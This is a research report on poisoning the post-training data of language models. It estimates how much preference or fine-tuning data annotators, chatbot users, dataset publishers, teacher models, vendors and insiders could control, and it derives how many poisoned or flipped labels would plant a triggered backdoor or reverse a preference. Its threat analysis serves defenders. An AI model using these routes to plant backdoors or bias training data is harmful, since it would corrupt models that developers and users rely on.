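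Developers also use gold questions, test items whose answers they already know. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a project on preferences between videos, used them for 5 percent of its pairs and discarded all data from any annotator who failed the checks. At that rate, an attacker who flips 20 randomly chosen labels has about a 36 percent chance of escaping detection, if they can't recognise the gold questions and a single wrong answer is enough to fail. With 100 flips, the chance is below 1 percent. A backdoor attacker faces less risk because they can answer every ordinary question honestly and lie only when the trigger is present. Gold questions are best at catching careless people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour, and there is no reason to think any of those participants were malicious.

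Agreement checks can also miss a dishonest annotator. OpenAI screened applicants partly by comparing their rankings with those of its researchers and looked for about 75 percent agreement, but a dishonest applicant can answer honestly until hired. Continued monitoring is more useful, but honest annotators disagree so much that it can easily miss a small attack. If an InstructGPT contractor flipped one label in ten, their agreement with colleagues would fall from about 73 to 68 percent. An honest contractor's score on a sample of 100 comparisons could easily vary that much by chance. Individual annotators are inconsistent too. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time.

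Anthropic judged its workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not filter workers by agreement, and its researchers agreed with them on only about 63 percent of a sample of comparisons. Judging workers by their writing may be a reasonable way to find good annotators, but it would not catch a malicious one who writes well.

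Anthropic's workers could have added a trigger to their prompts, but annotators who are assigned prompts cannot. Customers wrote about 80 percent of the prompts for which OpenAI's contractors ranked responses, and NVIDIA took its prompts from public conversation datasets. Community Alignment supplied some of the opening prompts but let annotators write every later message, where they could add a trigger.

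Rando and Tramèr suggest that developers have some people write prompts and others rank the answers, which would require an attacker to have accounts in both jobs. If work were assigned at random, an attacker who did 2.5 percent of each job would control both the prompt and the label in 0.06 percent of the pairs, or about 27 out of 42,500. This is well below the smallest number that Rando and Tramèr tested.

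### Users who submit conversations or rate answers

The customer prompts in InstructGPT's training data came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. OpenAI told Playground users that it might train on their data, and it excluded data from customers who used the models in their own products. It limited each user to 200 prompts, so one customer could supply at most 0.6 percent of the prompts for the reward model.

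Few customers came near this limit. The average customer supplied 5.35 of the reward-model prompts in the training data, or about 0.02 percent of the total. But some were much more active. Going by the averages in Ouyang and colleagues' paper, the roughly one in eleven customers whom OpenAI set aside for validation data supplied about 35 percent of all customer prompts collected for the reward model.

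The limit applied to user IDs, so someone with ten accounts could in principle have supplied 2,000 prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list, which would have slowed this down. OpenAI also removed prompts with the same long opening as another prompt, so an attacker couldn't have supplied one text hundreds of times with only the ending changed. But 200 different prompts that ended with the same short trigger phrase would probably have passed, although the attacker would still have controlled only the prompts.

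Public conversation datasets give users another route into post-training. HelpSteer3-Preference takes prompts from WildChat, a collection of about one million conversations between people and chatbots, and from ShareGPT, which has about 90,000 conversations that users volunteered. NVIDIA selected the WildChat prompts to balance topics and difficulty, and stated no limit per user. If one user had written 1,000 of the WildChat conversations, or 0.1 percent, and NVIDIA had sampled in proportion, about 24 of the 23,556 pairs with WildChat prompts would have used that person's prompts. The number might be higher for prompts on rare topics, because balancing the topics favours them. Again, the user would have supplied only prompts, since NVIDIA had other models write new answers.

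A user who rates answers has more influence in one respect, because the rating itself becomes the training label. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM Hypnosis* that developers often train on ratings from ordinary users as well as paid annotators. They cite OpenAI's admission that training on such feedback unexpectedly made one of its models too sycophantic. That episode shows that ratings can noticeably change a deployed model, although it involved a great many users and was not an attack.

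The user chooses the prompt and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, while the model writes the answer. At one rating a minute, a person could submit 250 ratings in just over four hours, which would be 0.025 percent of a million. Hilel and colleagues note that developers have considered such feedback safe partly because many users' ratings should dilute any one user's. Hilel and colleagues found that a few hundred malicious ratings were enough to plant false information, but in their main experiments these were 10 percent of the training data, a share that no single user of a popular chatbot could plausibly reach.

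Most of the controls for annotators don't work on ratings from users. In an ordinary chat only one person sees the answer, so the developer can't take a majority vote, and it can't easily insert gold questions. It could limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, but an attacker with several accounts would get around the limit. Checking the ratings with other people or an AI model would help more, but it would cost money.

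### When AI models write the labels

Many current datasets have no human annotators, so an attacker could not become one. According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues, the builders of several public preference datasets turned to GPT-4 for labels because early work by crowdworkers and volunteers was often poor. One of these datasets, UltraFeedback, is now often included in others. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) lists the sources of a held-out set of 24,806 pairs. Only 2,664 of them, or 11 percent, come from the human-labelled HelpSteer datasets, and the rest come from two versions of UltraFeedback. If training data had the same mix, an annotator who labelled 5 percent of the human-labelled pairs would supply only about 0.5 percent of the whole, though in a set this size that would still be about 133 pairs.

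Some preference labels don't require a person or a model to judge the answers. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model on a pool of about 109,000 pairs that combines human labels from HelpSteer3 with pairs of computer programs. Each program pair contains working code and a copy with bugs inserted, so the working version is the better answer by construction. *RightDiff* uses only about half of the pool, which halves the number of examples an attacker can expect to contribute. For its reinforcement learning stage, it picks pairs that the partly trained reward model judges correctly in two to six out of eight attempts. This rule would probably exclude many flipped labels, because when one answer is obviously better and the label marks the other as better, the reward model will disagree with the label nearly every time.

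AI labels can also replace human labels that have already been collected. In an experiment, *Cultivating Pluralism* kept PRISM's prompts and answers but replaced the participants' preference labels with new ones from a model based on GPT-4o. A PRISM participant who had lied about their preferences would have had no effect on the new labels.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still recruit human specialists for annotation, some directly and some through vendors. A specialist who labels a tiny share of the whole dataset may label a large share of the data on one subject. Only 1.1 percent of the coding pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, or about 97 pairs, involve the programming language Rust. At 96 comparisons a day, one Rust programmer could label nearly all of them in a day. But NVIDIA requires at least three labels per pair, so the other annotators would usually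 outvote that person.

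## How much data a dataset contributor, vendor or insider can supply

A single annotator rarely supplies more than a few percent of one dataset. Developers combine many datasets into a training mixture, and a single dataset often makes up 1 to 10 percent of it. Someone who controls a whole dataset can therefore reach the poison rates used in studies much more easily than an annotator can, if the poison gets past the developer's checks and doesn't make the dataset useless.

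### How large one source is

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes the SFT data for Tülu 3, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The mixture has 939,344 prompts from 19 sources. The largest source, a set of 149,960 maths problems that Ai2 generated itself, makes up 16 percent of the total. The largest outside source is Evol CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset that supplies 107,276 prompts, or 11.4 percent.

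The data for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, are less evenly divided among sources. Ettinger and colleagues list 16 sources for the smaller of its two models. A third of the examples come from the maths portion of one public dataset, OpenThoughts3, and the science and code portions bring that dataset's share to 41 percent. OpenThoughts3 repeats each maths problem 16 times with different answers, so the 752,997 maths examples come from only about 47,000 problems.

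*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the SFT data for one of NVIDIA's reasoning models. The data contains roughly 26.6 million examples in about 24 batches, sorted by subject and by the model that wrote the answers. The experiments in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) use a much simpler mixture of 200,000 conversations, all from three NVIDIA datasets.

| Mixture | Examples | Largest source | Median source | 1 percent of the mixture |
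|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 939,344 | 149,960 (16.0%) | 49,980 (5.3%) | 9,393 |
| Olmo 3 Think, SFT | 2,268,468 | 752,997 (33.2%) | 93,749 (4.1%) | 22,685 |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO | 200,000 | 40,701 (20.4%) | 4,078 (2.0%) | 2,000 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, SFT | about 26.6 million | 4.9 million (18%) | about 760,000 (3%) | 266,000 |
| *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, SFT | 200,000 | 100,000 (50%) | 50,000 (25%) | 2,000 |

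Twelve of Tülu 3's 19 sources each supply between 1 and 10 percent of the prompts, and four supply more. One source therefore contributes about the same share as the poison in published experiments, but that share contains far more examples. One percent of these mixtures is anywhere from 2,000 to 266,000 examples. Ten examples were enough to reach 1 percent in *PoisonForge*, but they would be about 0.001 percent of Tülu 3's mixture. *PoisonForge* describes a 1 percent rate as realistic for practitioners who download unverified datasets from public repositories such as Hugging Face. That is probably true for someone who fine-tunes a model on one small downloaded file, because its publisher could have poisoned any fraction of it.

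An attacker who wants to change a model's refusals may need to control only a tiny share of the training mixture. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 4,000 safety examples, or 0.015 percent of its SFT data. Someone who controlled all of them would have a subset rate close to 100 percent, with the remainder being a few refusals in other batches. An experiment whose lowest poison rate is 1 percent therefore provides little evidence about this attacker. Tülu 3 has far more safety data, about 12 percent of its prompts, but two of its three safety sources each supply 45 percent of that data.

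Developers can also give a small source more weight than its size suggests. *TrajLong* (2026), a project on training models for long tasks, takes about 92 percent of its SFT mixture from NVIDIA datasets. These include 5,115 records of software engineering work, which make up about half a percent of the NVIDIA records but supply about a tenth of the training tokens because they are long and the developers sample them more heavily. Someone who poisoned 500 of them would corrupt about 1 percent of the tokens.

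### Adding examples to a community dataset

Some public datasets accept contributions from volunteers, who can write both prompts and answers. Other volunteers or the organisers may review what they submit. If a developer then samples from the dataset at random, a contributor's poison rate is

(contributor's share of the source) × (source's share of the mixture)

The second factor usually makes this very small. Even someone who had written all the OpenAssistant prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data would have supplied only 7,132 prompts, or 0.8 percent of the total. In the Olmo 3 Think data, OpenAssistant's share is only 0.3 percent. Ai2 also had another model write new answers to those prompts, which would have replaced any answers from a malicious volunteer.

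Aya, a multilingual dataset that volunteers helped to write, is a much larger part of Tülu 3, with 100,000 prompts. Ai2 used only half of the available examples, so a volunteer who wrote 1 percent of Aya, or about 2,000 examples, could expect about 1,000 to be included. Those would make up 0.1 percent of the mixture. Ai2 kept a much smaller share of some other datasets, including only 50,000 of the nearly 22 million examples in OpenMathInstruct 2. An attacker who had added 1,000 examples to that dataset could expect two or three to reach the model.

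An ordinary contributor cannot poison 1 percent of a large mixture. They could realistically supply a few hundred poisoned examples, and a language model could help them write thousands. Their share of a subset may also be high if it covers a neglected area, such as a language with few other volunteers.

### Publishing a dataset that others merge

The publisher of a dataset controls every prompt and answer in it, and can usually change them until a developer downloads a copy. Anyone who took over the publisher's account on a hosting site would have the same control. The difficulty for an attacker is getting developers to use the dataset.

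Ai2 manually reviewed each public dataset it considered for Tülu 3, looking for variety, useful skills and clear licences. When a dataset was a compilation, Ai2 traced the parts to their origins. It rejected HelpSteer2 and removed part of UltraFeedback because both used prompts from ShareGPT, whose users had not agreed to let developers train on their conversations. This tracing is aimed at legal problems, and a dishonest publisher can attach a valid licence to poisoned data.

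For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues also tested candidate datasets by adding as many as 100,000 examples from each to a small base mixture and training a model on the result. A dataset containing only poisoned examples would presumably fail this test, but a mediocre dataset could pass. They found that nearly every dataset helped on at least one evaluation, so they kept at least part of each. When they replaced the code in the base mixture with NVIDIA's code dataset, the average score fell from 39.2 to 34.5 and only one of nine evaluations improved. The final mixture still includes 113,777 examples from that dataset.

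A sensible attacker would therefore publish a useful dataset and poison a small part of it. If they poisoned 5 percent of a median-sized source in Tülu 3, they would corrupt about 2,500 examples, or 0.27 percent of the mixture. To corrupt 1 percent of the mixture, they would have to poison nearly a fifth of that source, which seems possible if the poisoned answers look normal. Corrupting 10 percent is much less plausible, because even the largest outside source would have to be almost entirely poison.

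While preparing data for an earlier stage of Olmo 3's training, Ettinger and colleagues found copies of benchmark questions, sometimes including complete test sets, in existing datasets such as Flan and Nemotron. They removed over 60,000 examples to clear out one benchmark, DROP. Nobody seems to have planted these examples to cause harm, but tens of thousands of unwanted examples can evidently remain in well-known datasets until someone looks for that specific problem.

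A poisoned dataset could also reach several models, because developers reuse each other's data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models that Ai2 trained on the Tülu 3 mixture with only small changes. Two of them used a version with 939,104 prompts, 240 fewer than the original. Tülu 3 has exactly 240 "hardcoded" prompts, so Ai2 may have removed those and little else. Olmo 3 Think reuses Tülu 3's safety prompts, and another team reused Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

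NVIDIA's datasets have spread further. Nemotron-Science-v1 supplies a quarter of the conversations in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses it as pretraining data, along with Nemotron-SFT-Agentic-v2, which also supplies about four-fifths of the SFT mixture in *TrajLong*. Poison in a post-training dataset can therefore end up in another model's pretraining data. This reuse lets an attacker reach more models with the same work, but it doesn't raise the poison rate in any one model's data. A developer who resamples the data or replaces the answers may remove much of the poison.

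### Answers written by another developer's model

Developers often take only the prompts from a public dataset and have another company's model generate the answers. This "teacher" model can account for a larger share of the training data than any dataset. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, generated at least 14.5 million (about 54 percent) of the 26.6 million SFT answers for Nemotron-Cascade 2. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, generated the answers to all 89,642 safety prompts in the Olmo 3 Think data.

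Olmo 3 Think's DPO data depend even more on one supplier. Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated the preferred answer in all 200,000 pairs, and a much smaller Qwen3 model generated every rejected answer. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B also judged the answers to 21,387 chat prompts, about a fifth of the total.

These shares are far above 10 percent, but the maker of a teacher model has less control than a dataset's publisher, because it does not choose the prompts and may not know who is using the model. It would have to train a tendency into the teacher and hope that the tendency appears in answers to other people's questions. A backdoor would be a poor choice, because those questions would rarely contain the trigger. A general slant on some subject would be more likely to appear in the answers.

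Slants do get into training data this way, apparently by accident. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA audited its synthetic data and found that some teacher models occasionally wrote answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. NVIDIA removed those answers by searching for phrases such as "our values". Ettinger and colleagues filtered the Olmo 3 data to remove mentions of other model developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Filters like these work best on problems the developer already knows about and can describe in a list of phrases.

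Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) in which poisoning a teacher model with as few as 25 examples gave it a bias. Models trained on the teacher's answers showed the same bias more strongly. A few poisoned examples in one developer's data could therefore lead to a larger share of biased examples in another developer's data.

Developers check some kinds of answers more carefully than others. For the safety data in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA ran DeepSeek R1's answers through other models designed to detect unsafe text. These checks would probably catch a helpful answer to a dangerous request. Ai2 filtered the preferred answers in Olmo 3 Think's DPO data but not the rejected ones, reasoning that a bad rejected answer might still provide a useful contrast. But if the weaker model that wrote the rejected answers were unusually cautious about some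 subject, DPO could make Olmo less cautious about it.

Answers can also pass through several companies. DeepSeek and Qwen models wrote much of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, and *EngGPT2* (2026) then used that dataset to train another model. Any slant in the original answers could carry over to that model, even though its developer had no dealings with the companies behind DeepSeek and Qwen. The licence terms for the DeepSeek and Qwen models also apply to anyone who distributes a model trained on the dataset. The German-English model uses the dataset too, and both projects describe their models as "sovereign".

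### Paid vendors

A vendor may supply written answers, preference labels or reinforcement learning environments. Its share of one dataset can be very high. Scale AI and Translated supplied all of the annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, so at least one of them must have handled half or more of the labels. Collecting several labels per pair offers little protection if they all come from one dishonest company, which could change the file before delivery without recruiting dishonest annotators.

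A vendor would have to change the outcome of about 2,000 pairs to poison 5 percent of HelpSteer3-Preference. A vendor could plausibly have that much access, but its share of a finished model's training data would be much lower if the developer also used other sources. NVIDIA used prompts from HelpSteer3 to train Nemotron Nano 2 but had a Qwen model write the SFT answers. It used HelpSteer3 prompts again in a later reinforcement learning stage, where a Qwen-based reward model scored the answers. The vendors' labels could affect that stage only if NVIDIA had used them to train the reward model.

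The supplier of a reinforcement learning environment provides a task and a way to check the result, while the model being trained writes the answers. The supplier can still influence training by planting a check that rewards bad behaviour. Ai2's use of public datasets suggests how large a vendor's share could be, since an environment vendor would supply the same components. Of the 104,869 prompts in Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning data, 11,040 (10.5 percent) came from two coding datasets whose tests Ai2 used directly. For other coding data, Ai2 generated new tests and discarded those that its sample solutions failed.

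A planted test must also accept some of the model's answers and reject others. The Olmo 3 training method has the model write several answers to each prompt and drops the whole group if they all get the same reward, so a test that accepted or rejected everything would have no effect.

In 2025, Business Insider found that the data vendor Scale AI had left project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The files included labelled audio clips, standards for expressive speech and 700 prompts for an xAI project. Outsiders could edit some of the documents, and someone who changed a project's instructions could have influenced the work of many annotators at once. But editing instructions would not in itself have let them edit the training set, and the exposure is not evidence that anyone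 tampered with either.

In an earlier episode, reported by Inc. and relayed by Futurism, contributors flooded a Scale programme for training Google's AI systems with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme, "Bulba Experts", was supposed to employ specialists, and the spam included gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT. This is more direct evidence of access than the exposed documents, because these people could write training data and did submit bad data. They were probably trying to get paid for little work, however, and it is unclear how much of the spam reached Google's models. The account comes from Scale's internal documents, so the company had noticed at least some of the problem.

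The exposed spreadsheets also suggest that Scale was policing its workers. TechRepublic describes lists that labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and a file called "Good and Bad Folks". A malicious contractor who does careful work most of the time might well be rated favourably.

Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, suffered a breach in 2026. A breach like this can expose a customer's data without letting the intruder change it. To poison a model, the intruder would need write access to the files, and the vendor would have to deliver the altered version.

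A vendor has good reasons not to poison a customer's data deliberately. Its contracts may allow audits, and a developer that discovered the poison could sue and switch to another vendor. Other customers would probably leave too. The vendor would be risking its business on an attack that might not work, because it doesn't control the rest of the training. Google made a related point after contractors complained about their work rating answers from its chatbot, Bard. It said that it didn't rely on the raters alone to improve its AI, Fortune (2023) reported.

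None of the incidents at Scale or Mercor is a confirmed case of deliberate poisoning. This is weak evidence against the threat, since a developer might never discover a well-hidden backdoor. The commercial argument also applies less to individuals than to the company, because a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password loses much less if the vendor's reputation collapses.

### Insiders

An insider at a vendor can alter whatever that vendor delivers. An insider at the developer may be able to alter data from every source, along with the code that filters and combines that data. How much this attacker can alter depends mostly on how many changes colleagues would overlook, rather than on how many examples one person could write.

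Modern recipes give a developer's employee some efficient ways to poison training data. An engineer who changed the instructions to a teacher model could affect thousands of answers with one line of text. Another could raise the sampling weight of a small poisoned source, much as *TrajLong* legitimately gives extra weight to its software engineering records. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, someone with permission to edit the safety data could replace all 4,000 examples, though anyone who read a sample of them or tested the finished model's refusals would easily notice.

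ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training. The case is good evidence that even a junior insider can sometimes get enough access to damage a training run. It is weaker evidence about data poisoning, because a person can disrupt a run by changing code or settings without altering the training data.

An insider at the developer could plausibly have enough access to poison anywhere from 1 to 10 percent of the data, as well as the knowledge that some published attacks require. An employee with access to the complete dataset could write a short script to select the labels for the attack in *RLHFPoison*. They could also choose a much smaller attack, which would leave less for colleagues to find.

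## What theory says about the share and the number of examples needed

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends largely on how many honest examples contradict them. A simple model of preference training shows why an attacker must control a large share of the relevant data if the attack has no trigger, but might need only a handful of examples to plant a backdoor.

### Outvoting honest annotators

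Suppose a dataset contains m clean comparisons on one kind of prompt, such as requests for help with burglary. Each comparison offers a safe answer and a harmful one, and honest annotators choose the safe answer with probability 1 − n, where n is the label noise. An attacker adds k comparisons of the same kind and always chooses the harmful answer. The expected votes are:

- safe: S = m(1 − n)
- harmful: H = mn + k

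Let g be the reward model's score for the safe answer minus its score for the harmful one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted probability that the safe answer wins is σ(g), and training chooses g to minimise

−S log σ(g) − H log σ(−g)

The minimum is at σ(g) = S / (S + H), so the fitted preference simply matches the share of votes. It reverses when H exceeds S, which happens when

k > m(1 − 2n)

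With 200 clean comparisons, the attacker needs more than 200 poisoned pairs if there is no noise and more than 92 if there is 27 percent noise. The table gives the smallest sufficient number as a share of Rando and Tramèr's roughly 42,500 pairs.

| Label noise n | Poisoned pairs | Poison rate | Subset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 0.47% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 181 | 0.43% | 48% |
| 0.16 | 137 | 0.32% | 41% |
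| 0.27 | 93 | 0.22% | 32% |

The poison rate looks tiny, but the attacker has written a third to a half of all the comparisons about burglary. If the developer collected ten times as many burglary comparisons, the attacker would need ten times as much poison. Adding only cookery questions would lower the poison rate, but 201 pairs would still be enough. For an untriggered attack, the subset rate therefore matters more than the overall poison rate.

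An attacker who can change existing labels needs about half as many examples as one who can only add new ones, because each flip moves a vote from the safe side to the harmful side. In the example, 101 flips are enough without noise and 47 with 27 percent noise, provided the attacker can pick out labels that favour the safe answer.

The 27 percent figure is roughly how often InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other. It is probably too high as an error rate, because two annotators who each err independently 16 percent of the time will disagree on about 27 percent of pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 percent. The noise should be lower still when one answer is plainly dangerous.

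Random noise cannot reverse a preference by itself as long as the noise rate n is below one half. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the noise pulls DPO's fitted probability towards one half, multiplying its distance from one half by 1 − 2n. If people truly prefer an answer 95 percent of the time, 27 percent noise reduces the fitted figure to about 71 percent, which leaves the attacker a smaller majority to overturn.

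Developers can correct for random noise. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that the developer knows the flip rate ε, though in practice its method tunes ε by cross-validation. If L(a, b) is the DPO loss when a is the preferred answer, y⁺ the labelled winner and y⁻ the loser, the corrected loss is

[ (1 − ε) L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε L(y⁻, y⁺) ] / (1 − 2ε)

This correction doesn't help against the attacker in the example. With the correction, the safe answer's effective weight is proportional to S(1 − ε) − Hε, and the harmful answer's is proportional to H(1 − ε) − Sε. These weights are equal exactly when S = H, so the preference still reverses at the same number of poisoned pairs. The correction makes the model more confident in whichever answer has the majority, even if the attacker created that majority.

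Reversing the fitted preference may also not be enough to change what the finished model writes. The optimal model after PPO or DPO multiplies the SFT model's odds of a harmful answer by (H/S)^(1/β). When H equals S, this factor is 1 and the model behaves as it did after SFT. If β = 0.1 and the SFT model is 1,000 times more likely to give the safe answer than the harmful one, the attacker needs about twice as many harmful votes as safe ones to make the harmful answer more likely. In the noiseless example, that takes about 400 poisoned pairs, compared with 201 to reverse the fitted preference.

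### Why a trigger changes the budget

Now suppose every poisoned prompt contains a string that no honest contributor uses. If the model treats prompts with the string as a separate kind, m is zero for that kind. The attacker has written all the relevant comparisons, so the subset rate is 100 percent whether the poison rate is 5 percent or 0.0005 percent. The formula then requires only k > 0. With S = 0, the best-fitting probability of the safe answer is zero, even if the attacker supplied only one pair.

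Nobody should expect one pair to be enough in practice. This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. Bradley–Terry preferences: a single score for each answer explains the votes, apart from random noise.
2. Full fitting: training continues until it reaches the minimum of the loss.
3. No generalisation: comparisons on one kind of prompt have no effect on another.

The Bradley–Terry assumption matters least here, since any model that matches the vote shares will reverse at the same point. Full fitting is a less safe assumption, because developers usually stop after a few passes over the data, when the model may not yet have learned what the trigger means. The third assumption is false for language models, because a burglary question followed by a strange string still looks like a burglary question, which the model has learned to refuse.

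A slightly richer model allows for this. Let the safe answer's advantage be a on ordinary prompts and a + b on prompts with the trigger, so that clean data about ordinary prompts also affects triggered ones. Suppose m clean comparisons all favour the safe answer, k triggered comparisons all favour the harmful one, and a penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) keeps the weights small. The triggered preference reverses when a + b falls below zero. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero at that point gives

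k = 2λa, where a(1 + eᵃ) = m / (2λ)

With λ = 1, the smallest attacks that work are:

| Clean comparisons | Poisoned pairs, no trigger | Poisoned pairs, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 22 |

Clean data still make the backdoor harder to install, but only slightly. They raise the model's log-odds of refusing, which grow roughly with the logarithm of m, so a thousandfold increase in clean data only about doubles the amount of poison needed. The exact numbers mean little, because λ = 1 is arbitrary and the model is given the trigger as an input, whereas a real network has to learn to detect it.

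The result also depends on how the penalty scales. The calculation adds up the loss over all examples and keeps λ fixed. If the developer averages the loss and keeps the same penalty, λ in effect grows with the dataset, and the million-comparison backdoor needs about 9,300 pairs, nearly the same share as in the smaller dataset, instead of 22. Training for a fixed number of updates has a similar effect, because a larger dataset dilutes the poisoned examples and the model trains on fewer of them. So theory doesn't establish that the count always matters more than the rate for a backdoor. But if regularisation is weak and the model trains on every example, one would expect the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found in pretraining.

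A common trigger word, such as the "How" that Wang and colleagues used, loses much of the advantage because the votes from honest prompts containing that word also count.

### The fewest labels an attacker must flip

Some real comparisons affect training more than others. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) works out how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker can change labels but not prompts or answers, and wants the reward model to reach a chosen target with as few flips as possible.

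They start with a reward model that computes d fixed features for each answer and learns only how to weight them. The matrix Φ has one column for each of the N pairs, containing the features of one answer minus those of the other. The vector θ₀ lists the original probabilities that the first answer wins each pair, and θ_A lists the probabilities after some existing attack. When training has converged, the labels θ affect the reward model only through the d numbers in Φθ, so two sets of labels with the same Φθ train the same reward model.

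The cheapest equivalent attack is therefore the smallest change ζ that solves

minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ₀) and 0 ≤ θ₀ + ζ ≤ 1

This is a convex problem, so standard software can find the best solution. If the attacker minimizes the number of flips, it becomes a linear program. When N is much larger than d, many different sets of labels have the same effect, and the attacker can often replace many weak flips with a few influential ones.

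Kusaka and colleagues also bound the minimum cost. Let P be the projection onto the patterns of label changes that the reward model can detect, and let u = P(θ_A − θ₀). For a cost measured in flips, the lower bound is

(sum of the squares of u) / (largest absolute entry of u)

If θ₀ + u stays between 0 and 1, the attacker can use u, and the upper bound is the smaller of the original attack's cost and the sum of the absolute values of u's entries. Otherwise the upper bound uses a mixture of u and the original attack. When each pair has only one label, θ_A contains only zeros and ones, and the mixture is the original attack, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a lower cost. In tests on artificial data, the sum was still a good guide to the actual cost, and was about three to four times the lower bound.

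The practical method takes an existing attack, solves the problem above and rounds the result to labels that a person could give. On artificial data it saved flips once the number of pairs was about five times the number of features. On real data, Kusaka and colleagues applied it to the *RLHFPoison* attack for longer answers, starting with 5 percent of labels flipped, and then trained whole models with DPO:

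| Dataset | Pairs | Flips before | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | about 150 | none |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | about 3,700 | 8–13% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | about 8,040 | 20–30% |

Even the best result needed about 5,600 flips, far more than one careful annotator could make in a month. Using fewer flips also weakened the attack in some cases. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the method removed 30 percent of the flips, but the increase in answer length fell from 55 to 27 percent. The experiment doesn't include an attack that drops 30 percent of the flips at random, so it is hard to tell how much the careful selection helped.

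The attacker also has to know every pair, its current label, and the features the developer's model computes for it. This attack therefore needs an insider, as the original *RLHFPoison* attack does, although the paper describes the attacker as an annotator.

The theory covers models with fixed features much better than models that learn new ones during training. If the features can change, then in the worst case for the developer, a single condition replaces the d conditions, which could make the attack far easier. Kusaka and colleagues consider this worst case too pessimistic because training would have to settle on exactly the features that suit the attacker.

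### Guarantees for added and corrupted pairs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds new pairs instead of flipping labels. They assume linear rewards and an attacker who knows the clean data and can write answers with any required difference in features. For RLHF with single-turn answers, one of their results is that the attacker needs no more than

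(λ‖ω‖² + 2N‖ω‖) / 0.28

added pairs, rounded up, where N is the number of clean pairs and ω is the list of weights that defines the attacker's target reward. For λ = 1, ‖ω‖ = 1 and 42,500 clean pairs, this is about 305,000 pairs, or seven times the clean dataset. With no clean data it is only four. Nika and colleagues don't discuss triggers, but the case with no clean data resembles a backdoor whose prompts nobody else uses. The resemblance is imperfect for the reason already given: clean data about ordinary prompts affects triggered ones too.

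These are upper bounds, so they describe attacks that would succeed but don't rule out smaller ones. The paper's lower bound for DPO subtracts N, so for a large enough clean dataset it falls below zero and rules out no attacks. This is partly because the clean data might already favour what the attacker wants. None of these results gives a percentage of poison below which a developer is safe. The constructed attacks also consist of identical pairs, or of two repeated pairs for DPO, which a developer could remove by deleting duplicates.

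Defenders have tried to prove that some corruption is tolerable. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker can inspect the dataset and rewrite any fraction ε of it. They fit the reward model to the 1 − ε of the data that it fits best, then choose a policy cautiously. Their bound on the loss in performance grows roughly in proportion to ε if the clean data cover every direction in feature space, and to √ε or ε^(1/4) under weaker assumptions. Cutting the poison from 5 to 0.5 percent would reduce these bounds by factors of about 10, 3.2 and 1.8.

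The constants make the guarantees useless for a language model. The strongest guarantee requires the coverage of the clean data, ξ, to be at least 5ε. If each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 4/d, where d is the number of features, because the variation must spread over all d directions. Llama-2-7b has 4,096 features, which limits ε to about 0.02 percent, or eight poisoned pairs out of 42,500. The guarantee also requires on the order of a hundred billion pairs. Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in a simulated grid world and left language models to future work.

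Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, measure an attack by the number of preference labels it flips. They use a result from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), which shows that if a policy's log-odds are linear in fixed features, flipping a pair always shifts the pair's DPO gradient by βv, where v is the feature difference between the pair's two answers. A developer can therefore calculate before training starts how much damage each flip could do. Yang, Xu and Lai's simplest defence, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects.

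Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the training gradient can then move from its clean value. The limit scales with K/N, but it does not guarantee that Trim-K tolerates a higher poison rate than ordinary DPO, and they acknowledge that their theorem does not rank the methods. Ordinary DPO has a similar limit, the total damage of the K worst flips divided by N, and the general formula for Trim-K is never smaller than that. Deleting good data also does harm.

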